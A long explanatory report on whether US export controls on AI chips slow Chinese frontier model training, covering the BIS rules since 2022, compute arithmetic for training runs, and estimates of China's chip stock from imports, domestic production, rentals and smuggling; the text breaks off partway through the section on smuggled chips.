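# Do Export Controls on AI Chips Slow China's Frontier Training?

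## What do the chip controls restrict, and what would count as slowing training?

US export controls on AI chips require companies to get a licence from the US government before sending the most powerful AI processors to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first of these rules in October 2022 and has rewritten them several times since. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes the aim as limiting Chinese companies' access to the computing power they need to develop and run frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date. People disagree about whether the rules achieve this, partly because they are answering different questions.

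### What an AI chip does in training

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training sets their values. The computer takes a batch of text, uses the parameters to predict each next word, measures how wrong the predictions were, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this for many thousands of batches. Nearly all of the work is multiplication and addition, in large blocks that do not depend on one another. An AI chip is a processor with thousands of small arithmetic units that work through those blocks at the same time.

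"Compute" means the computing power used in training. Engineers measure it in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) for a task and in FLOP per second for a machine. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, or piece of a word, in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and in practice reaches perhaps 40% of that. Training this model would take one H100 about 475 years, or 10,000 of them between two and three weeks.

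Training on ten thousand chips at once depends on how fast data reaches them as well as on their arithmetic speed. Each chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory in the same package as the processor, to keep its arithmetic units busy. It also needs fast links to its neighbours, because the chips have to combine their results after every batch. Stocks of chips are commonly measured in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak arithmetic speed. This measure is useful for adding up mixed stocks, but it ignores memory and links, so it is somewhat misleading for chips where either is unusual.

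Developers use compute for final training runs, experiments and inference. A final training run is the large run that produces the model they release. Experiments are smaller runs, done before and between final runs, that test data, methods and settings. Many of them lead nowhere. Inference is the use of a finished model to answer customers or do work. These categories overlap. In reinforcement learning, now a large part of training, a model writes many attempts at a problem and a program scores them, so much of the "training" compute goes to inference. All three uses draw on the same stock of chips, so a company that is short of chips has to decide which use to cut back.

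### The rules from 2022 to early 2026

The October 2022 rules covered a chip only if it exceeded two limits, one on arithmetic speed and one on the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded both. Nvidia then made versions for China, the A800 and H800, with the same arithmetic speed but slower links, and sold them legally for about a year. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed criterion, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. The same month, it extended its restrictions on chipmaking equipment, which already covered China and Macau, to 21 other countries under a US arms embargo, according to the trade-law summary *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. The equipment restrictions are also relevant because they limit how many AI chips China can make for itself.

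Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed and faster memory. Because inference often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic, the H20 was a poor chip for training and a good one for serving users. Nvidia's published specifications show what each round of rules was aimed at:

| Nvidia chip | Arithmetic (trillion FLOP per second) | Memory speed (TB per second) | Link speed (GB per second) | Treatment for sale to China |
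|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 2.0 | 600 | Caught in October 2022 |
| H100 | 989 | 3.4 | 900 | Caught in October 2022 |
| H800 | 989 | 3.4 | 400 | Legal until the October 2023 rules |
| H20 | 148 | 4.0 | 900 | Legal until April 2025; reopened that summer |
| H200 | 989 | 4.8 | 900 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |

In December 2024 BIS extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) itself. This affected Chinese chip designers more than Nvidia's customers. A company such as Huawei can design a capable processor and still be unable to ship it in volume because it can't get enough memory to package with it.

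Each revision before 2025 had tightened the rules, but that year some changes tightened them and others loosened them. In January the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In April the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence even for the H20, in effect a ban, and in July it reversed that decision. In December President Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. This was a bigger change than the return of the H20, because the H200 matches the H100 in arithmetic speed and has much faster memory. For the first time since 2022, there was a legal way to sell China a full-strength training chip, though not the newest one.

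The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) formally eased the controls in January. It told officials to judge licence applications for the H200, equivalent chips and less advanced ones case by case, where they had previously presumed they would refuse. Nvidia's most advanced chips stayed off limits. Under the new conditions, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships for use in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). The Chinese recipient must also screen its customers so that it does not rent the chips to people whom the US government has not authorised. The number of H200s that reached Chinese buyers then depended on Beijing as well as Washington.

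### Renting chips abroad

All these rules govern where a chip goes and who receives it. Since November 2023 a Chinese company has needed a licence even for chips that it installs outside China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) reminded exporters in May 2026 that this requirement still applied. But the controls did not bar a Chinese company from using chips over the internet if, for example, a Malaysian operator had bought them. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this to an advisory opinion of January 2009, in which BIS concluded that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, a position it confirmed in 2014. Rep. Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, told Congress that remote access gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions, ABC News reported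 in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), and the House has passed his bill to close the gap.

The executive branch acted before the Senate did, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires a licence for exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of advanced chips to overseas data centres that "remotely supply significant volumes of compute" to companies headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5. That group is the US list of arms-embargoed countries and includes China. The rule's stated purpose is to undermine those companies' ability to use American chips to train advanced models. Recommender systems, the software that shops and social networks use to choose what to show people, are exempt.

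The licence is still required for moving the chip, and the rental contract is evidence of what the chip is for. According to Morrison Foerster, a supplier needs a licence if it has "knowledge" at the time of the transaction that the chips will go into a data centre that provides such companies with more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot avoid the requirement simply by not asking. The requirement also applies when a data centre changes its customers after the chips have arrived, and when the chips sit inside a foreign-made server.

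The threshold is easier to judge as a number of chips. Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores roughly 15,800, so twelve million units equal about 760 H100s, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, with a main run of just under two months. On 760 chips of the same speed, that run would have taken nearly five months. The rule therefore allows experiments and small models but covers runs near the frontier, which now use tens of thousands of chips or more.

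BIS adds up the compute of "linked data centers", facilities networked to share work as one. This makes it harder to split a large training run across several sites. It seems to do less to restrict a company that rents several hundred chips at each of several unconnected sites. Those chips would work well for experiments or inference, though they would be useless for one large run.

Data centres that already provided significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Large-scale renting was therefore possible for anything Chinese developers released in 2026. It is less clear whether such renting was always lawful. Wiley reads the old position as permitting it, while Morrison Foerster notes that the new rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the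 legal status of earlier deployments.

The rule also requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter files reports. Foundries, which make chips to other firms' designs, now have more limited options for showing that a design falls outside the controls. The rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule as well. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS described the rule as a whole as bringing the treatment of remote access into line with that of physical shipment.

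### What "slowing training" means

The claim that these rules slow Chinese training has two links. The controls have to leave Chinese developers with less compute than they would otherwise have had, and having less compute has to delay their models. As a rough formula:

delay = (compute withheld) × (delay per unit of compute withheld)

Export controls slow training only if they reduce the computing power available to Chinese developers and that reduction delays their models. The reduction is smaller if developers smuggle chips, rent them or buy Chinese ones instead, or if they would not have bought American chips anyway, because of the price or because their own government objected. The delay is smaller if something other than chips sets the pace. Economists call the limit that sets the pace the binding constraint, meaning the one that would bring the result forward if it were loosened. A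 developer gains little from more chips if its data is not ready, or if its engineers have not yet worked out how to train a larger model without the training run failing halfway. It also gains little if it can copy most of a rival's progress by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

So proving one link does not prove the claim. Customs records can show that few chips arrived, but not when models were trained. A Chinese executive's complaint about a chip shortage is evidence on the second link, but perhaps not about the American rules, since AI chips are also scarce in countries that aren't subject to export controls.

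The second factor in the formula also varies. A developer may lose its first thousand chips without harm if it can drop its least promising experiments, but losing its last thousand may leave it unable to train the model. The size of the effect therefore depends on which scenarios one compares, and people who argue about the controls tend to have one of three comparisons in mind without saying which.

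Historians of the policy compare the actual world with one in which the United States never imposed controls. This is the largest change and the hardest to estimate. Without controls, Chinese companies could have bought the best chips for four years, and would presumably have built different data centres, hired different people and tried different approaches. Chinese chipmakers would have had better equipment but faced more competition from Nvidia. Beijing might have had less reason to push its companies towards domestic chips.

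An official deciding on a licence application faces a much narrower question, which is what would happen if a developer got slightly more or slightly fewer chips than it has today. This is the question of marginal chip access. A small change can have almost no effect even if the controls as a whole have held China back by a year, but it can matter quite a lot to a company that is a few hundred chips short of what its next run needs.

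The comparison that matters most to Congress is between current enforcement and full enforcement from now on, with smuggling stopped and large rentals closed off. The difference depends on how much of China's present compute comes through those channels. The record since 2022 is only a partial guide, because a policy with large gaps for four years may have done little but could still do a great deal once those gaps are closed.

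The word "slow" is also ambiguous. In the ordinary sense, a developer that is short of compute is slow only if it waits and releases the same model later. It could instead keep to its training schedule (the dates on which it starts, finishes and releases its major models) but release a weaker model. Or it could train the model it wanted on time and then ration it by charging higher prices, limiting usage and running fewer AI agents inside the company.

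Release dates alone don't show whether a model is weaker than intended. The capability lag, the time between a US model reaching some level of performance and the first Chinese model reaching it, does reflect this, because a weaker model today means that the intended level arrives later. Neither measure captures rationing, which may matter a lot to an army or an economy that wants to run the model at scale. Over time, rationing can also affect training, because a company with fewer users earns less money to spend on the next run.

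An imaginary developer has 10,000 H100-equivalents, of which it owns 2,000 and rents 8,000 in Malaysia. It plans a final training run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, starting when the data is ready on 1 June. At 40% of peak speed, the run takes 87 days and ends in late August. With another 500 chips it would take 83 days, but Washington refuses a licence for them. Nobody outside the company would notice the four-day delay, and a critic could fairly say that the licence decision had no effect on Chinese AI.

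Suppose instead that Washington cuts off the rented chips. On the remaining 2,000, the same run takes about 434 days and ends in August of the following year. The developer would probably not wait that long. It could stop after 87 days, with a fifth of the compute, and release a weaker model in August as planned. It could also look for chips elsewhere, and the delay would then depend on how soon it found them. With the same company, model and chips, the controls cause a delay of four days in the first case and up to a year in this one.

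## When does a shortage of chips delay a training run?

The two delays in that example, four days and up to a year, come from one formula. A training run lasts as long as the number of operations it needs, divided by the number its chips perform each second:

run length = C / (N × P × u)

A training run takes C / (N × P × u) seconds, where C is the compute it needs in FLOP, N is the number of chips, P is the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and u is utilisation, the share of that peak the chips reach in practice. A run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, takes 12.5 million seconds at 40% utilisation, or about 145 days. On 20,000 chips at the same utilisation, it takes about 72 days.

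### How long a run takes

Utilisation matters as much as the number of chips, so a developer with slow links or slow memory loses time even if it has all the chips it wants. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, assumed 15 to 35% utilisation for pre-training on the H800, which has slower links. Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which the model learns from general text. At 15%, the run above would take 386 days on the same 10,000 chips.

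Chips also break down. In a cluster of tens of thousands, one fault can stop all the others, and the run has to resume from its last saved copy. To account for this, Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, also include the share of elapsed time in which a run makes progress. They estimate this share at 40 to 75% for a large run on Chinese chips. They also estimate that Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, needed about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pre-training, assuming that Moonshot used as much text as a rival did. A run of that size would take about 49 days on 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, with a range of 33 to 146 days depending on utilisation and failures. It would take about five days on 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s. A GB300 has roughly five times the raw arithmetic speed of a 950DT, but trains a model eight to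 ten times as fast.

The simplest response to a chip shortage is to train for longer. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and many developers could accept a longer run. Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, but estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile (the plausible range is six to 14). Beyond that point, a developer would do better to start later with better chips and methods.

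In nine months, 10,000 chips at 40% utilisation can perform about 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. The same chips would need nearly four years to complete that run, which is too long to be practical.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia could, on paper, complete a training run the size of Grok 4's. *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI's profile of the site, estimates that it has 81,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, the run would take about six months. At 30%, the rate Huawei reported for a much smaller cluster of its own chips, it would take about eight months, not counting time lost to failures. Huawei would have to dedicate the whole site to the run throughout.

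### A release is a chain of steps

A developer needs more than chips before it can start. It also needs a method that works at the planned size, a prepared set of training data, and money. The run starts on the day the last of these is ready:

start date = the latest of (chips ready, method ready, data ready, money ready)

Suppose that the chips will be in place on day 60 and the method and data on day 120, so the run starts on day 120. If export controls delay the chips by 60 days, the run still starts on day 120. If they delay the chips by 90 days, the run starts on day 150. Only chip delay beyond the first 60 days postpones the run, so the effect of a small delay is weak evidence of the effect of a large one.

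A trained model also needs chips to serve its users, and a shortage can affect this service before it affects training. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions for Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand had exceeded its compute. K3 was already trained and on sale, so the shortage affected customers rather than its training.

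A developer can also keep its release date by training a weaker model. In the earlier example, the developer needs 20,000 chips to train with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 72 days. If it has only 10,000, it can plan for 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of training for 145 days. It would normally decide this before training starts, because the best model size depends on the available compute, and a run stopped halfway usually produces a worse model than one planned for half the compute.

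A smaller run does not by itself prove that a developer was short of chips. OpenAI, which export controls do not restrict, used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. Each previous GPT generation had used about 100 times more compute than the one before it.

### Converting a shortfall into time

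Waiting for chips and shrinking the training run both set a developer back. We can compare the two setbacks by how long the developer takes in each case to reach the level it would have reached with all its chips.

The calculation uses effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods and data. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given result, it doubles effective compute. Suppose that effective compute grows g-fold a year, and that a developer has only 1/k of the compute it would otherwise have had. It catches up with its own counterfactual level after t years, when gᵗ = k, and so:

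delay in years = ln k / ln g

If, for example, hardware grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, g is 12. The delay then grows much more slowly than the shortfall. Having half the compute delays a run by about three months, and having a tenth delays it by about 11 months.

More recent estimates of g are higher. Compute for training frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. This component of g is fairly certain, with a range of four to six. The other component, efficiency improvement, is much less certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and 50. Epoch's work on the longest worthwhile run assumed threefold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports a median of about tenfold from direct comparisons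 between models, but the individual comparisons range from twofold to 400-fold, which is too wide to settle the rate.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Delay from having half the compute | Delay from having a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 8× (hardware 4×, efficiency 2×) | 4.0 months | 13.3 months |
| 12× (the illustration) | 3.3 months | 11.1 months |
| 15× (hardware 5×, efficiency 3×) | 3.1 months | 10.2 months |
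| 50× (hardware 5×, efficiency 10×) | 2.1 months | 7.1 months |
| 300× (hardware 6×, efficiency 50×) | 1.5 months | 4.8 months |

On Epoch's best guesses, a developer with a tenth of the compute is about seven months behind. Uncertainty about g changes this estimate less than one might expect, because the delay depends on the logarithm of g. Between the top and bottom rows, g rises almost 40-fold, but the delay falls by less than a factor of three. Faster progress shortens the delay from a given shortfall, although each month of delay then represents more progress.

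The right g is the growth rate of the developer that is behind, which may be lower than the leader's. In January 2025 Epoch AI found that the compute used to train the largest Chinese language models had grown 2.9-fold a year since late 2021, against 4.8-fold elsewhere. At that rate, Chinese developers would need about two years to reach the compute others were already using, which implies that they were using about one-eighth as much. (Another way of fitting the trend gives 3.5-fold growth and a year and a half.) The two-year estimate doesn't include gains from better training methods. If efficiency also improves threefold a year, g is 8.7 and closing the same eightfold gap takes about one year. But the gap would widen by about two-thirds each year if both compute trends continued, and it had other causes besides export controls.

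The formula also assumes that efficiency improvements help every developer equally, but some evidence suggests that developers with more compute gain more from them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM at different sizes. According to Epoch AI's summary of the results, the transformer was about six times as efficient in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. If the same pattern holds for newer ideas, a developer short of chips also gains less from each idea, and the formula understates its delay. But the largest experiments used only around 10¹⁸ FLOP, hundreds of millions of times less than Grok 4's training run, so this extrapolation is quite uncertain.

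Copying reduces the compute a developer needs to catch up. A developer that can see which of its rivals' ideas succeeded, or that can train on a stronger model's outputs, needs less compute than the leader did to reach the same level, but it still has to run the training. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that even a company that understood a rival's new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for its own run, and the rival would keep improving in that time.

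Finally, g may fall. Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and on current trends runs will reach the nine-month limit around 2027. If growth slows after that, the same shortfall in chips will cause a longer delay than it does now.

### Where the chips go

So far the formulas have dealt with the final training run, which is the smaller part of what a developer does with its chips. Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on compute for research and development with the estimated cost of the final runs for the models they released:

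| Company | Compute spending on R&D | Share that went to final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (Q4 2024 to Q3 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The money that didn't go to final training runs went to experiments, generating artificial training data, and models the companies never released. The percentages are rough. About 40% of the estimate for MiniMax's final-run compute comes from a guess about a single video model, and without its video models, the share of the company's spending that went to final runs falls to about 12%. The percentages are also based on dollars, and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so experiments probably made up a smaller share of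 computing operations than of spending.

OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and inference for users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If final runs were still a tenth of R&D compute, they used only about a twentieth of the total. Research may take a larger share in future. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about very rapid progress, a leading company devotes 35% of its compute to experiments and 20% to generating training data.

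A developer can lose a lot of chips and still train a model on time. Suppose it has 100 units of compute for R&D and plans to use 15 for the final run. If it loses 30 units, it can keep 15 for the run and cut everything else from 85 units to 55. The model comes out on the planned date and at the planned size. The loss affects the following generation, because the experiments the developer dropped were supposed to produce the method and data for that model.

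A shortage of chips can delay a run even when the chips for the run itself are ready early, because developing the method also takes chips. In the example, the chips were ready on day 60, 60 days before the method and data. Suppose that 80 of the 120 days spent on the method went on experiments, run one after another because the developer had too few chips to run them side by side, and 40 went on thinking and programming. With twice as many chips for experiments, the method would have been ready on day 80. If the data could also have been ready by then, the run would have started 40 days earlier. In that case, the shortage of chips delayed the run by 40 days, although the developer would have recorded the cause in its project plan as "method not ready".

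The loss is smaller for a developer that can learn from others which experiments to skip. For this reason, Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits the prediction and Z.ai does not, but Denain and Wu say that three companies are too few to tell whether it holds.

### Can researchers replace chips?

A developer with few chips might instead hire more researchers, who could choose experiments more carefully and waste fewer of them. Economists describe a trade-off like this with a production function, which gives output as a function of inputs. The usual choice has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

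F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is the effective amount of research, K is the compute available for it, L is researchers' labour, and γ is the weight of compute relative to labour. The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other.

As σ becomes very large, the function turns into a weighted sum, γK + (1−γ)L, and enough researchers can make up for any loss of compute. As σ approaches zero, output depends only on the scarcer input, so extra researchers are useless without chips to test their ideas on.

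When a developer loses half its compute, the effect on its research output depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers. In this example, the developer starts with one unit of each, weighted equally. If the two are perfect substitutes, output falls by 25%, and the developer can recover by hiring 50% more researchers. If σ is 1, output falls by 29%, and the developer needs twice as many researchers to recover. If σ is zero, output falls by half, and hiring more researchers does not raise it.

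In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Researchers' wages rose relative to the price of compute during that period. A company that can easily substitute compute for researchers should have responded by using much more compute per employee, so the size of the response indicates σ. Their basic estimate is 2.58, which means that chips and researchers can replace each other quite easily. With that value, the developer in the example would need about 60% more researchers to make up for losing half its chips.

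The other version measures research compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it is enough to run. Results from a small model do not always carry over to a large one, so as frontier models grow, a useful experiment needs more compute. This version gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers cannot substitute for experiments at all.

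So the same data give nearly opposite answers, and neither is very reliable, partly because there are only 27 observations. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Wu's later work with Denain suggests that research takes several times more compute than final training runs. The wrong ratio would not affect σ if the true ratio was constant, but it would if the true ratio changed over the decade. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation in the second version, which probably pushes the result towards zero. In the basic version, σ drops from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently.

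Later work has not settled the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats compute for experiments, training and inference as separate inputs, any of which could hold back progress if the others cannot replace it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) mentions that a shortage of compute for experiments could hold back progress, but leaves this to future research.

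The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, is more confident that chips matter more than people. In its model, a thousandfold increase in researchers, all as good as the best humans, speeds up progress only 25-fold because they have to share the same chips. The group concludes that even two to four times as much talent would do little for China. These results follow from the model's assumptions, and nobody has observed anything like them. The group also notes that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on staff. That shows compute is a large cost, but a company could split its budget this way whether σ was high or low.

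Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, seems to agree with the AI Futures Project. Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* describes minutes in which Liang told investors that "the biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources". He knows DeepSeek's limits better than any outside economist, but he was also asking for money to buy compute at the time, which gave him a reason to emphasize the shortage.

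### Pooling chips in one project

Export controls reduce a country's supply of chips, but even a country with a small share of the world's chips can equip one developer for a large training run by diverting chips from other uses. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares this to a manufacturer with few production lines, which can still make a flagship product but can't make many products or sell them widely. On that view, the controls limit how many Chinese companies can be at the frontier, how many models they can train at once and how many users they can serve, well before preventing any particular run.

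The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%. In its scenario, China pools two-thirds of its share in one national project, which gives that project 10% of the world's compute. American chips remain spread among many companies, and the leading one has 15 to 20%. So although the United States has five times as much compute as China, its leading company has only 1.5 to 2 times as much as the Chinese project. With g at 12, that gap amounts to a delay of two to three months. The group forecasts that China will lag by three to six months.

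Newer estimates lower both sides of the comparison. About 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025. If China pooled two-thirds of its 10%, OpenAI would again have more compute than the Chinese project, by a factor of 1.5 to a little over 2. The result depends a good deal on which chips one counts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the share owned by Chinese companies at just over 5%, excluding smuggled and rented chips. Pooling two-thirds of that would leave OpenAI with roughly three or four times as much compute, a lead of five to seven months at the same g.

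Pooling chips would be harder than adding up their numbers. A training run needs chips that work closely together, and Tech Buzz China and Cunningham note that chips from different Chinese makers use different software, links and number formats, so developers can't simply combine them in one cluster. Developers could reserve a uniform set of Huawei chips for the main run and use the rest for experiments and inference.

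China's chips are also initially spread across many companies. DeepSeek had barely 1% of world compute when the AI Futures Project made its comparison. In July 2026 Liang reportedly told investors that DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips. If they were all 950DTs, pre-training a model the size of Kimi K3 on them would take about five months, and DeepSeek would need other chips to serve its users during that time. Three companies with that many chips each could cut the time to under two months by pooling them for one company's model, but the other two would then have no chips to train their own.

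### Delays that the controls cause indirectly

Some causes of delay have nothing to do with export controls. A new method may not work, a dataset may contain errors, or investors may lose patience. Chips can also be scarce for everyone. Transformer reports that American developers put off larger pre-training runs partly because they had run out of GPUs (the type of AI chip Nvidia makes), and Epoch AI observed in May 2026 that the price of renting a GPU had risen by about 30% that year. A Chinese developer that could buy chips freely would still have faced this shortage.

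Other delays have technical causes but would not have happened without the controls. The most important come from moving to Chinese chips, whose software is "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable", according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. DeepSeek reportedly could not complete a successful training run for its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter models on Ascend 910C chips* lists the reported reasons as unstable performance, slow links and gaps in the software. These are engineering problems, but a company with as many H100s as it wanted would have had little reason to try training on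 Ascend chips.

Successful training runs on weaker chips can also take extra engineering work that no measure of compute would show. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic chips and found that memory was the main bottleneck. Its engineers divided the model among the chips in six ways and designed parts of it to use less memory and arithmetic, according to Tech Buzz China and Cunningham. Some of that work will make later models cheaper to train, but the rest was needed only because the chips were weaker.

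Export controls can also delay a developer indirectly by raising the price of compute, even if the developer attributes the delay to a lack of money. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that the controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies than it would otherwise be. A developer with a fixed budget can then buy only five-eighths as much compute, which at a g of 12 sets it back by a little over two months.

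A delay counts as an effect of the export controls if it would not have happened had the developer been free to buy the chips it wanted. This test may not give a clear answer where Beijing was also pressing companies to use domestic chips. A delay from a failed run on Huawei's hardware is due to the American controls if Nvidia's chips were unavailable, but to Chinese policy if the developer could have bought them and Beijing told it not to.

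## How much computing power do the controls keep from Chinese developers?

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that Chinese companies had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (H100e) around the end of 2025, or roughly an eighth of the world's AI compute. Its 90% range is 1.8 to 4.8 million. The controls have withheld the difference between this stock and what the companies would have had if they could have bought chips freely. Any estimate of that difference is rough, because the stock is uncertain by a factor of more than two and nobody can observe what the companies would otherwise have bought.

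### Where the chips come from

Chinese developers have five sources of compute. They import chips legally, buy chips made in China, buy Chinese designs that foreign factories made for front companies, buy smuggled chips, and rent chips abroad. ChinaTalk estimated each source separately, except that its domestic total includes the chips made through front companies:

| Source | Estimate (H100e) | 90% range | Main evidence |
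|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Sellers' public accounts |
| Chinese chips, wherever made | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Company reports |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | Simulation from known cases |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Simulation from known projects |

The figure for legal imports is the most reliable, because the sellers are public companies. But H20s, which are better for running models than for training them, make up nearly half of it. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, equivalent to 224,000 H100e, and only about 116,000 H800s, the best training chip they could legally buy before 2026. The total leaves out the H200, since ChinaTalk could not confirm any orders.

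Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the Chinese chips, with about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 of the faster 910Cs. Alibaba comes second in compute. It has sold about 470,000 chips, but they are so much slower that they add only about 70,000 H100e.

Much of this "domestic" compute has foreign parts. Epoch AI reports that Huawei got around $500 million of wafers from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC in 2024 through a front company, in breach of the controls. A 910C that was taken apart contained processors made by TSMC and memory made in South Korea. If most 910Cs are like that one, up to 500,000 of the 904,000 H100e in ChinaTalk's figure depended on parts China could not then make in quantity.

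ChinaTalk also worked backwards from the compute that Chinese companies need to train their models and serve their users. This gives a minimum of 558,000 H100e, including 128,000 for training. ChinaTalk then assumed that the companies use only 20% of their total capacity, which gives 2.8 million H100e, the same as its earlier estimate. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the result depends on the assumed 20%. If the companies used 40%, the total would be 1.4 million.

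A reader of ChinaTalk's first estimate pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOP (10¹⁵ operations) per second at the end of 2025. If the government counted 16-bit operations, that is about 1.6 million H100e, close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China. If it counted 8-bit operations, which an H100 performs twice as fast, the total is about 0.8 million H100e.

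### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the median estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of the computing power in China.

Epoch AI made two estimates of how many chips were smuggled into China, one from the sellers' side and one from the buyers' side. For the first, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say were diverted or went missing, which came to almost 300,000 H100e, about 90% of it from two cases. It then lowered the total to account for allegations that might be false or exaggerated, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. Assuming that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, it got a median of 530,000 H100e. For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers in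 China by the number of chips each sells in a year, and got a median of 700,000.

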